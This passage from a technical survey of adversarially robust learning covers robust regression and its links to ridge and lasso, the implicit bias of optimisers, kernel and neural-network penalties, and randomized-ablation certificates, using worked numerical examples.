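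Mesterharm and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They divide the features into groups, train a separate classifier on each group, and take a majority vote. With 900 features in nine groups of 100, a changed feature can corrupt only one of the nine votes, however extreme its new value is. Changing K features can therefore reduce the correct label's lead by at most 2K votes. Counting the clean test examples with a lead of at most 2K gives a bound on the error under attack.

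In a test of recognising italics in printed characters, a majority vote of 25 such classifiers misclassified about 6% of 5,248 clean test examples. With five features corrupted, the count put the error rate at 10% at most. Allowing for chance in the test sample at 95% confidence adds 1.7 percentage points to that bound. Smaller groups of features make the vote tolerate more corrupted features, but give each classifier less information. Mesterharm and colleagues prove that majority votes of this kind cannot avoid this trade-off. Roughly, tolerating twice as many corrupted features means giving each classifier half as many features.

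## Theory of the trained solution

Many classifiers can share the lowest worst-case loss, in which case the weights that robust training returns depend on the training algorithm as well as the objective. Regression is simpler in this respect.

### Squared loss under a per-example budget

In linear regression without a bias, the prediction is w·x and the residual is r = y − w·x. The adversary can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖_* in either direction, and does the most harm by moving it away from the target. The worst squared loss, from which Stefansson and colleagues start, is therefore

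(|r| + ε‖w‖_*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*².

With r = 2, w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1 under an ℓ∞ limit, this is 4 + 2.8 + 0.49 = 7.29.

Ridge regression adds only λ‖w‖₂² to the squared loss, and the lasso adds only λ‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 limit, the last term above is a ridge penalty with λ = ε². Under an ℓ∞ limit, the middle term looks like a lasso penalty, but its coefficient includes the size of the residual, so the penalty weakens as the fit improves.

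A problem with one feature and one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, shows how much this changes. Ridge regression gives w = 1/(1 + λ), and the lasso gives w = 1 − λ/2 until λ reaches 2, so both shrink the weight as soon as λ is positive. For w between 0 and 1, the robust loss is (1 − (1 − ε)w)². It is lowest at w = 1, which fits the example perfectly, for every ε below 1, and at w = 0, which ignores the feature, for every ε above 1.

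### When ridge and lasso are exactly robust

Suppose the error is a norm g of the vector of residuals, not squared, and the adversary may add to the data matrix any matrix Δ whose induced norm, the largest ratio g(Δv)/h(v), is at most λ. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that the worst-case error then equals the error on the unaltered data plus the penalty λh(w).

Let X be the data, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let g be the ℓ2 norm. Choosing ℓ2 for h as well gives ‖y − Xw‖₂ + λ‖w‖₂, and choosing ℓ1 gives ‖y − Xw‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁. These are ridge regression and the lasso with unsquared ℓ2 norms. Bertsimas and Copenhaver treat the missing squares as a technicality because adjusting λ gives equivalent problems. They add that keeping the squared loss requires more complicated uncertainty sets.

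For the lasso, the condition on Δ is that every column has length at most λ. The lasso therefore protects against an adversary who disturbs each feature separately, by a limited total amount across the dataset. This protection doesn't work as a substitute for robustness to feature deletion. Deleting a feature from every example changes its column by the column's full length. If λ is large enough to allow this for every feature, the adversary can delete all the features at once, because the limit applies to each column separately. The worst-case error is then at least ‖y‖₂ for any weights, and w = 0 achieves this bound, so zero weights are optimal. A limit on the number of deletions, such as K in FDROP, avoids this problem.

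Bertsimas and Copenhaver also interpret the elastic net, which combines both penalties, as protection against two disturbances at once. They use λ to limit every entry of one disturbance, but by their later theorem, the resulting set of disturbances doesn't give an exact penalty for this loss. Limiting the length of each column instead fixes the example.

The same theorem settles the per-example budget. If the loss is the sum of absolute residuals, each example adds exactly ε‖w‖_* to it, and the penalty nε‖w‖_* is exact. The penalty is also exact, without the factor n, if the loss is the largest absolute residual. For the ℓ2 error there are only bounds. When every entry of the data can change by up to ε,

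‖y − Xw‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ ≤ worst-case error ≤ ‖y − Xw‖₂ + √n ε‖w‖₁.

The upper bound is exact when all residuals have the same size, and the worst case approaches the lower bound when one residual is much larger than the others. With 1,000 examples, the two penalties differ by a factor of about 32, so ε gives only a rough guide to the matching λ. A matching λ may not exist. Bertsimas and Copenhaver construct cases in which no solution of the robust problem solves the penalised problem for any positive λ, and the reverse.

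### Fitting the training data exactly

With more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit every target exactly. Their residuals are zero, so the worst-case loss of each example is ε²‖w‖_*², which is lowest for the vector with the smallest dual norm. Stefansson and colleagues show when this vector also has a lower worst-case loss than every vector that doesn't fit exactly.

The argument compares the cost of a small error with its benefit. Let αᵢ be the rate at which the smallest possible norm rises as the target yᵢ rises. Missing this target by a small amount r in the right direction lowers the norm by |αᵢ|r, which lowers |residual| + ε‖w‖_* by ε|αᵢ|r on all n examples. It also raises this quantity by r on example i. The error doesn't pay as long as nε|αᵢ| ≤ 1, so exact fitting is optimal if and only if

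ε ≤ 1/(n maxᵢ|αᵢ|).

α maximises Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ subject to ‖Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ 1. If there are several solutions, the threshold uses the one whose largest entry is smallest. Ridge regression behaves differently because r² is flat at zero, so a tiny error adds almost nothing to the loss. Its fit is therefore inexact for any positive λ and approaches the minimum-norm fit only as λ goes to zero.

A large enough budget makes zero weights optimal. For a fixed budget ε per example, this happens once ε reaches ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖/Σᵢ|yᵢ|.

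Stefansson and colleagues prove both results for their whole family of adversaries. Each adversary has budgets t₁, …, tₙ for the n examples, and these satisfy ‖t‖ₚ ≤ n^(1/p)ε for some p from 2 to infinity. Infinite p gives the fixed budget, and p = 2 gives the objective √(average r²) + ε‖w‖_*. The threshold for exact fitting is the same for every p above 2 and usually higher for p = 2.

As an example with ℓ2 changes, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), with targets 4 and 1. The minimum-norm exact fit is w = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and α is (2/3, 1/3).

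| How the examples share the budget | Exact fit is optimal up to | Zero weights are optimal from |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget for each (infinite p) | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Cap on the sum of squares (p = 2) | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When the adversary's fixed budget is just above 0.75, the trained model no longer exactly fits the first example, whose target adds more to the norm. If the targets contain noise, a model trained with a budget below the threshold fits that noise exactly, so robust training doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting.

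A larger budget can help, and Stefansson and colleagues work out how large it should be. They assume that the features are bounded and that each target is a true linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. If the budget ε is proportional to √(log d / n), with a large enough constant, then with high probability the mean squared difference between the learned and true functions on the training inputs falls as 1/√n. The rate improves to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, if the changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, few of the true weights are nonzero, and the features are not too strongly correlated.

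The right ε doesn't depend on the noise level, whereas the ordinary lasso needs a larger λ for noisier targets. Noisier targets leave larger residuals, which strengthen the middle term of the robust loss. In simulations with ten features, five of them with a true weight of 3, the error fell roughly as 1/n for p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity.

These results concern accuracy on unaltered inputs, and they require a budget ε that shrinks as the dataset grows. With 100 times as many examples, the recommended ε is about ten times smaller. Collecting more training data doesn't make a faulty sensor more accurate, so a budget chosen this way acts as a regulariser and may be far too small to cover the fault.

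### The most robust classifier on separable data

For separable classification, one can avoid choosing a budget by looking for the classifier that withstands the largest one. Among linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the most robust is the one with the smallest dual norm. This result comes from a 2009 book on robust optimisation by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, and Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) revisit it in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*.

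An attack of size ε lowers each margin by at most ε‖w‖_*, so a classifier withstands all attacks smaller than its smallest margin divided by ‖w‖_*. Multiplying w and b by a positive number changes neither this ratio nor any decision, so we can scale every separating classifier until its smallest margin is 1. The ratio is then 1/‖w‖_*, which is largest when ‖w‖_* is smallest.

Two training examples show how the answer depends on the attack. Let (2, 1) have the label +1 and (−2, −1) the label −1, with b = 0. The table lists the weights with the smallest ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and the size of attack each withstands.

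| Weights | Norm they minimise | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | ℓ1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | ℓ2 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | ℓ∞ | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

All three classifiers label the training data correctly, and each is the best against one kind of attack. With 0/1 features, deleting K words is an ℓ1 change of size at most K. A classifier that withstands ℓ1 attacks larger than K therefore also classifies every training email correctly after any K deletions. The converse does not hold, because an ℓ1 attack can also increase features or make them negative.

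Adversarial training with a fixed ε doesn't necessarily find the most robust classifier. Faghri and colleagues point out that it minimises the average loss, so lower losses on other examples can outweigh a confident mistake on one.

### How the optimiser chooses a norm

Ordinary training can find the most robust classifier without any adversary or penalty. On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the weights grow. The weights therefore never converge, but their direction approaches a limit that depends on the optimiser.

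Gradient descent is a steepest-descent method. Each step of such a method goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for the step's size, and the methods differ in the norm used to measure that size. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

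In the two examples above, the gradient at zero weights is proportional to (2, 1). Starting from there, gradient descent therefore moves along (2, 1), coordinate descent along (1, 0) and sign gradient descent along (1, 1), which are the three rows of the table. By symmetry, each method keeps its direction at every later step.

Faghri and colleagues derive the general result from a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues. On any separable dataset, steepest descent on the exponential loss e^(−margin) with small enough steps converges in direction to a maximum-margin classifier for the norm used in the descent. Coordinate descent therefore gives the most robust classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent against ℓ2 attacks, and sign gradient descent against ℓ1 attacks. Later work extends the theorem to logistic loss for gradient descent. The result leaves out the bias, but one can add a constant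 feature or centre the data first. If one adds a constant feature, its weight counts towards the norm, so the result only approximately matches robustness to an adversary who can't change the bias.

As its coefficient shrinks to zero, a norm penalty leads to the same classifiers. With the hinge loss, as shown earlier, any coefficient below the largest geometric margin is small enough. Without a penalty, the hinge loss reaches zero after finitely many steps and training can stop anywhere in a large set of solutions, so the optimiser's implicit bias towards a norm has no comparable effect.

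To check the theory, Faghri and colleagues generated random separable data with 100 features and between about 3 and 100 examples. For each kind of attack, the matching optimiser and the matching penalty gave the most robust classifiers, and their advantage grew as the number of examples fell. Adversarial training did equally well only when it was set to the largest attack budget that any classifier could withstand. Finding that budget otherwise requires training several models.

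This robustness applies only around the training examples. A small change can still flip the label of a new email that lies close to the boundary, and Faghri and colleagues leave accuracy on new data to other theories. The optimiser also determines which norm the robustness applies to, which is useful only if that norm suits the real disturbance. For example, gradient descent protects against ℓ2 changes even if the real changes are of another kind.

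### Gradient descent on the robust loss

When training does include an adversary, the optimiser's norm and the attack's norm both affect the solution. Feng and Paudice study gradient descent on the robust logistic loss with ℓ∞ changes of up to ε. They assume that the data stay separable under every permitted change, leave out the bias and use the full dataset at each step. They prove that the direction of the weights converges to the w of length 1 that maximises the smallest value of

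y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

The ℓ2 length constraint comes from gradient descent, and the ℓ1 norm comes from the attack. In the example with inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the solution is proportional to (2 − ε, 1 − ε) for ε below 1. Its direction is (2, 1) without an attack and (3, 1) at ε = 0.5. From ε = 1 it is (1, 0), the classifier that coordinate descent finds. A moderate attack budget therefore gives a compromise. At ε = 0.5, the classifier withstands ℓ∞ attacks of up to 1.75, compared with 1.67 for ordinary gradient descent and 2 for the best classifier.

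Earlier proofs of this convergence needed step sizes that become exponentially small as the number of features grows, but Feng and Paudice's proof allows any constant step size. They also show that after t steps the distance from the final direction shrinks in proportion to ln ln t / ln t, a rate that can't be improved in general. This expression is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, so training may stop long before the direction reaches its limit.

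Feng and Paudice also construct datasets on which the robust loss rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually decreases steadily even if large steps make it fluctuate at first. For any number of steps T above 64/ε, with ε below 2, they give a dataset on which the robust loss after T steps exceeds a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size.

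Their dataset has a single example with one strong feature and a huge number of features too weak to survive the attack. The weak features should have zero weight, but each step overshoots zero because the ℓ1 norm has a kink there. Each overshoot is tiny, but together they outweigh the gain from the strong feature. No guarantee can therefore hold for all datasets at once, although on any fixed dataset the loss does go to zero at a rate of about 1/t. The construction is extreme and needs about 1.6 billion features for T = 100. The problem comes from how gradient descent handles the kink, so a solver that treats the norm separately, like the projection method of Shen and colleagues, need not have it.

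In most applications, training uses one example or a small batch at a time. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analyses this case for ℓ2 attacks and two classes of normally distributed inputs. Each class has its own mean and covariance, and the covariances share the same principal axes. Every step uses a fresh example, and the number of steps is proportional to the number of features, d. As d grows, the randomness averages out, and the worst-case loss and the distance to the best weights follow curves that one can compute by solving a system of differential equations. Over a fixed training period, the deviation from these curves shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d, as long as the weights stay bounded and the loss stays smooth along the way.

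For least squares with a single class centred on zero, Sabelli finds that robust training behaves like ordinary training with a ridge penalty and a step size that both change along the way. The expansion of the squared loss explains why. Let s be the standard deviation of the residuals. Because they are normally distributed, their average absolute value is about 0.80s, so the average worst-case loss is

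s² + 1.60εs‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

If s and w are not zero at the minimum, setting the gradient to zero gives the same equation as ridge regression with

λ = (ε² + 0.80εs/‖w‖₂) / (1 + 0.80ε‖w‖₂/s).

With s = 1, ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, λ is about 0.083, roughly eight times the ε² that the last term alone would give. But λ depends on the ratio of ‖w‖₂ to s, which isn't known before training. Sabelli identifies this ratio as what governs the dynamics. When training converges, the final weights solve a ridge problem whose λ satisfies a similar self-consistent equation, adjusted for the step size.

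Sabelli also proves that, unlike in ordinary least squares, no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, even when the targets contain no noise. Assuming normally distributed data is more suitable for pixel or sensor noise than for word counts, most of which are zero, so these curves are unlikely to predict the training of a spam filter precisely.

### Whether robustness explains generalisation

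Xu and colleagues explain why SVMs do well on new data by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. Their explanation depends on pairing the examples in the two sets.

Take n training examples and n test examples. A test example can pair with a training example if both have the same label and their inputs are at most c apart, and no example may belong to two pairs. The hinge loss of a paired test example exceeds that of its partner by at most c‖w‖₂. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake,

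share of test errors ≤ share of unpaired test examples + average training hinge loss + c‖w‖₂.

It remains to show that most test examples can be paired with training examples. The proof divides the possible inputs into cells of diameter c, separately for each label, so that any two examples in the same cell can be paired. As n grows, the numbers of training and test examples in each cell become relatively closer. With T cells, the expected share of unpaired test examples is at most √(T/(2n)), which goes to zero for any fixed c. Letting c shrink slowly as n grows then leads to consistency, meaning that the error approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. Linear classifiers can't approach this error for every distribution, so the full result needs a sufficiently flexible kernel.

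The difficulty is that T is large. Suppose each of the d features lies between 0 and 1. A cube of diameter c has sides of length c/√d, so covering all inputs takes about (√d/c)^d cubes for each label. The table uses c = 0.5 and rounds up the number of cubes along each side.

| Features | Cells | Training examples that bring the bound on unpaired examples to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 900 |
| 10 | 565 million | 28 billion |
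| 57 | 9 × 10⁶⁸ | 4 × 10⁷⁰ |

Changing the shape of the cells doesn't remove the exponential growth. Real data may occupy only a small part of the space, and then far fewer cells matter. However, for emails with 0/1 features the problem is worse than the table suggests, because two different emails are at least 1 apart. With c = 0.5, a test email can pair only with an identical training email.

The argument also makes little use of the equivalence, because it needs only the theorem's upper bound, which holds on separable data too. Standard theory for linear classifiers makes better use of the size of the weights. For a classifier without a bias, if the weights have length at most B and the inputs have length at most R, the expected gap between the hinge loss on new data and on n training examples is at most 2BR/√n, even for the worst weights within the limit. For 57 features between 0 and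 1, B = 1 and n = 4,000, this is about 0.24, and the number of features matters only through R. Xu and colleagues' proof establishes consistency, but it doesn't explain why SVMs generalise at realistic sample sizes.

### Unequal costs for the two classes

Even the best robust classifier can be less accurate on unaltered inputs, and the loss may fall mainly on one class. We can separate two causes in a model with normally distributed features. The inputs have mean μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, with independent noise of variance 1 in every feature, and the classifier is the linear one that makes the fewest errors under attack.

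The first cause is that the attack makes weak features useless. Suppose the classes are equally common and the adversary can change each feature by up to ε. The best weights are then the entries of μ, each moved towards zero by ε, or set to zero if its absolute value is smaller than ε. With μ = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, only the first feature keeps any weight. This lowers the error under attack from 36.2% to 30.9%. But the four discarded features are together as informative as the first, so the error on unaltered inputs rises from 7.9% to 15.9%, equally for both classes.

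The second cause is an unequal number of examples in each class. Suppose that 90% of the inputs are positive, that μ has length 2 and that the adversary can change each input by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. The direction of the weights stays the same, because the attack affects all directions equally. But the attack in effect moves each class mean closer to the midpoint, from a distance of 2 to 2 − ε. The classes then overlap more, so the best bias favours the common class more strongly. For weights of length 1, this bias is ln(9)/(2(2 − ε)).

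| ε | Bias | Error on the larger class | Error on the smaller class | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.1% | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 2.20 | 0.001% | 57.8% | 5.8% |

These are errors on unaltered inputs. At ε = 1, the overall error has risen by less than one percentage point, but the error on the smaller class has more than doubled. At ε = 1.5, the classifier gets most of the smaller class wrong. As ε approaches 2, it labels everything positive. Faghri and colleagues likewise observed that a classifier trained adversarially with a very large budget always predicts the most frequent label.

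Giving both classes equal total weight in training sets the bias to zero in this model. The error is then 2.3% for both classes at every ε below 2. The overall error is higher than the 1.9% at ε = 1, but the smaller class's error is far lower.

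## Kernels and neural networks

For a linear classifier, a change δ moves the score by exactly w·δ, whatever the input. The equivalence between robust learning and a norm penalty depends on this property, which nonlinear scores lack. Kernel classifiers have it in a transformed space, but there it is harder to say what the adversary is doing. Neural networks have it only approximately, and only near each input.

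### Changes in the feature space

A feature map Φ turns an input x into a longer, possibly infinite, list of numbers Φ(x). These lists form the feature space. The classifier's score is w·Φ(x) + b, which is linear in Φ(x) but usually curved in x. A kernel k(x, x′) equals the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) and can be evaluated without computing Φ. The norm ‖w‖_H is the length of w in the feature space and, like the ℓ2 norm, is its own dual.

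Xu and colleagues show that their theorem also holds in the feature space of a kernel. If no linear classifier in that space separates the points Φ(xᵢ), and the adversary can change these points by a total of c, then the worst-case hinge loss is the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖_H. A standard kernel SVM is therefore robust to changes in the feature space, but not necessarily to changes of the same size in the input.

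Many changes in the feature space don't correspond to any input. If x is a single number and Φ(x) = (x, x²), all real inputs lie on a parabola. The adversary in the theorem may move (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), although the only input with first coordinate 1.5 has second coordinate 2.25. This does no harm to the guarantee as long as the budget covers every change that a real adversary can make. To check this, Xu and colleagues use

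‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖²_H = k(x, x) + k(x + δ, x + δ) − 2k(x, x + δ).

If the kernel is smooth, a small δ makes the right-hand side small. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−a‖x − x′‖₂²), the distance in the feature space is √(2 − 2exp(−a‖δ‖₂²)). With a = 1, this gives:

| Size of the input change (ℓ2) | Size of the change in the feature space |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.41 |

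The distance stays below √2, however large the input change. Deleting ten words from an email with 0/1 features gives ‖δ‖₂² = 10, so with a = 0.01 the email moves by 0.44 in the feature space. A budget of 0.44 for each email therefore also covers the deletion of any ten words.

The guarantee is useless if the kernel isn't smooth. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 if two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to an input, however small, moves it by √2 in the feature space. An SVM with this kernel gives every new input the same label, so its error can stay at 50% however much training data it has.

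Even with a smooth kernel, the adversary in feature space can be much stronger than the real one. Let w = Φ(x₀) for a Gaussian kernel with a = 1 and b = 0. The score of x is then exp(−‖x − x₀‖₂²), which is highest at x₀. Changing x₀ by up to 0.5 can lower its score by at most 0.22 and can't raise it. The matching feature-space budget of 0.67 allows the score to move by 0.67 in either direction.

### Why Gaussian kernels give only an upper bound

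A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training inputs, because the weights in a sum of the points Φ(xᵢ) can be chosen to give those inputs any scores. The theorem's assumption that the data are not separable therefore fails unless the same input appears with both labels. Xu and colleagues note that when it fails, the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖_H is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

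In practice, this gap often makes no difference to the trained classifier. On separable data, robust training and the norm penalty still have the same solutions if the total budget c exceeds the largest geometric margin, and this also holds in the feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, every Φ(x) has length 1 and all dot products are positive, so two examples are always less than √2 apart. The boundary must pass between the classes, so the geometric margin is at most half this distance, or about 0.71. Any total budget above 0.71 is therefore large enough, provided both classes occur in the training data. In software that averages the hinge loss over 1,000 examples, this means any penalty coefficient above about 0.0007.

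### Kernel regression with a budget for each example

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, study squared loss and give every example its own budget ε in the feature space. If f is the learned function, the worst-case loss of one example is

(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖_H)²,

which has the same form as in linear regression. They prove that this is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for all input changes that move Φ(x) by at most ε. Attacking the input directly would mean maximising a curved function of δ, for which there is generally no efficient exact method.

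For a Gaussian kernel with a = 1, a feature-space budget of 0.1 covers input changes of up to 0.07. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for this kernel gives 0.23 because their derivation omits a square.

Repeated kernel ridge regression solves the training problem. Each round minimises weighted squared loss plus λ‖f‖²_H, then updates the weights and λ. An example with residual r gets the weight 1 + ε‖f‖_H/|r|, so examples that f fits well count for more. The new λ is ε² plus ε times the average absolute residual divided by ‖f‖_H. A small constant prevents division by zero. The method usually needs only a few rounds, but solving each one exactly takes time that grows with the cube of n.

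As in linear regression, noisier data strengthen the penalty automatically, and Ribeiro and colleagues derive an error bound from this. Let σ be the noise level and R the norm of the true function. For Gaussian and similar kernels, with ε proportional to 1/√n, the mean squared error at the training inputs is at most of order σR/√n. Kernel ridge regression achieves this bound only if one chooses λ using the ratio σ/R. If this ratio is unknown, its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. For σ = 0.1 and R = 1, the second bound is about ten times the first, ignoring constants.

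They also tested robustness to changes in the input. The table shows their R² scores on Abalone, a regression benchmark. R² is the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions explain, and a negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, λ from cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
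| Feature-space budget proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space budget of 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space budget of 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ input changes | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default budget improves robustness without measurably reducing ordinary accuracy, while the largest budget gives the best result under the ℓ∞ attack but lowers ordinary R² by a third. The model in the last row did surprisingly little better than ridge regression, even though it was trained against the same kind of attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because they give the baseline's training budget as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table, and a poorly optimised baseline would be easy to beat. They leave classification to future work.

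### A penalty on the input gradient

A neural network has no fixed feature map, because training changes all its layers. One can still ask how its loss responds to a small change in the input. Let L(x) be the loss of one example with the network's weights held fixed, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to the input. For small δ, L(x + δ) is approximately L(x) + g·δ. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of g·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε‖g‖_*, so

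worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖_*.

For a linear classifier with hinge loss, whenever the margin is below 1, g is −yw and the penalty becomes the usual ε‖w‖_*. With logistic loss, g shrinks as the margin grows.

The approximation gets worse as ε grows. Suppose the input is a single number x and the score is 1 − x², so the classifier labels everything between −1 and 1 as positive. The hinge loss of a positive example is then x². At x = 0.5, the loss is 0.25 and its gradient is 1.

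| ε | True worst-case loss | Approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The error is ε², so doubling the budget quadruples it. At ε = 0.5 the adversary can push the example onto the boundary, where the hinge loss is 1, but the approximation gives only 0.75. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero for every ε, even though any change larger than 1 causes a mistake. Training on the gradient penalty alone can therefore produce a loss that is flat at the training points and steep a short distance away.

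Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The scores of such a network are linear within regions of the input space and change slope only where a unit switches on or off. The linear approximation of the scores is therefore exact until the attack moves the input into another region.

### How it differs from weight decay

The gradient g depends on the example as well as the weights. Suppose a network has one ReLU unit and its score is v·max(0, ux). With u = v = 1, the gradient of the score is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the network computes the same function, so it is equally vulnerable and has the same gradient penalty. But the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises, rises from 2 to about 100. The gradient penalty is zero for negative x, because small changes to such an input don't affect the score, whereas the weight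 decay penalty doesn't depend on x.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, extend the idea to networks with several output scores. They use the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each input feature. Its operator norm is the largest change in the scores, measured in an ℓq norm, that an input change of ℓp size 1 can cause. With a single score, the Jacobian is the score's gradient, and its operator norm is the gradient's dual norm. For a linear classifier, this is again ‖w‖_*.

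Their theorem states that, under strict conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian at each training input. The network must be piecewise linear, and ε must be small enough that the attack stays within one linear region. The adversary must maximise the ℓq distance between the scores before and after the attack, which isn't the loss usually used to train classifiers. It must also find the attack by gradient steps in the limit of infinite step size, and p and q must each be 1, 2 or ∞.

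Roth and colleagues also tested the idea beyond these conditions, on CIFAR-10. They set the strength of each penalty so that all the regularised models matched the adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered images. Networks trained with the data-dependent penalty were as robust as adversarially trained ones. A global penalty, which limits the norm of each layer's weights without looking at the data, gave hardly any protection. Limiting every layer also restricts how steep the network can be in parts of the input space where there are no images. Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty both made the network much more linear near the data, so the approximation stays accurate up to about the ε used in training. A normally trained network is much less linear there, and the approximation describes it less well.

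They also explain why a penalty on the input gradient, or training against a single gradient step, protects poorly against many-step attacks. Suppose the first feature moves the first score at a rate of 3, and the second feature moves the second score at a rate of 1. An ℓ2 change of size 1 can shift the scores by 3 if it is all on the first feature. But if the loss gradient at the current scores has direction (0.1, 0.995), almost entirely along the second score, the input gradient points mostly at the second feature, and one step along it shifts the scores by only 1.29. Repeating the calculation from the shifted scores gives 2.84, then 3.00, so a many-step attack finds a direction that a one-step penalty misses.

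### An exact penalty on the decision boundary

An exact equivalence returns if one places no restrictions on the classifier and counts errors directly instead of using a surrogate loss. An example then contributes to the worst-case error for one of two reasons. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or the classifier gets it right but assigns the other label to some input within ε. Therefore

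worst-case error = ordinary error + probability that an input is correctly classified but within reach of the other label.

Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, write the last term, the penalty, as ε times a "nonlocal total variation", which measures the length of the decision boundary. It is nonlocal because it depends on every point within ε of an input, not only on the boundary.

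For example, let inputs be spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and let the probability of a positive label rise steadily from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. The best classifier without an attack divides the square with a vertical line down the middle, and its error is 25%. With ε = 0.05, another 5.25% of inputs are correctly classified but within reach of the line. Dividing this by ε gives 1.05, close to the line's length of 1. At ε = 0.01 the result is 1.01. With a winding boundary twice as long, whose bends are wide compared with ε, the attack would add roughly twice as much error.

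In general, a boundary's length adds more to the penalty where the data are dense. Bungert and Schmitt cite earlier work showing that, as ε goes to zero, the penalty divided by ε approaches the length of the boundary weighted by the density of the data, if that density is continuous. A boundary through an empty gap wider than 2ε adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty also does not depend on the size of the weights, so doubling w and b in a linear classifier leaves it unchanged, whereas a norm penalty would double.

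Another earlier result that Bungert and Schmitt build on makes the search over all possible boundaries a convex problem by letting the classifier output any value between 0 and 1. The best unrestricted classifiers can be constructed from its solutions. Bungert and Schmitt add a dual formula for the penalty. The largest output within ε of an input equals the largest average output that any probability distribution on that neighbourhood can give. Choosing one such distribution for every input defines a random walk with steps of at most ε, and the penalty is the maximum, over pairs of such walks, of an expression that is linear in the classifier.

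Image-denoising algorithms already use formulas of this kind, and Bungert and Schmitt say that similar ones could apply to adversarial training. They also point out that training usually computes a gradient at the attack it has found, which standard theory justifies only if the worst attack is unique. Their results are purely theoretical, and a network can't represent every decision boundary that an unrestricted classifier can.

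### Deletion when features interact

None of these approximations suits deletion well, because deleting a feature can be a large change. In a network, the effect of deleting one feature also depends on which others remain, so one cannot find the worst deletion by sorting contributions the way FDROP does.

Suppose a small ReLU network computes the score 4·max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ − 2, and all three features equal 1, so the score is 3. Deleting x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the score unchanged because the maximum is still 1, while deleting x₃ lowers it by 1. With K = 2, ranking the features by these separate effects would select x₃ and one of the others, leaving a score of 2. The worst choice is x₁ and x₂ together, which lowers the score to −1. An exact search therefore has to consider combinations of features, and an image of 784 pixels has about 3 × 10¹⁸ sets of eight pixels.

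### Certificates from randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, avoid this search by hiding most of the input at random. Their method keeps s of the d pixels, chosen uniformly, replaces the others with a symbol for "missing", and classifies what remains with a network. It repeats this many times and returns the most common predicted class. The network trains on images with pixels removed in the same way.

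Levine and Feizi encode missing pixels differently from black ones, whereas FDROP treats them the same. For greyscale images, they represent a pixel of brightness v by the pair (v, 1 − v) and a missing pixel by (0, 0), which does not correspond to any brightness.

Suppose an adversary changes K pixels in any way, including deletion. If a random selection contains none of the changed pixels, the network receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same answer. The probability of each answer can therefore change by at most the probability that the selection contains a changed pixel, which is

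Δ = 1 − C(d − K, s)/C(d, s),

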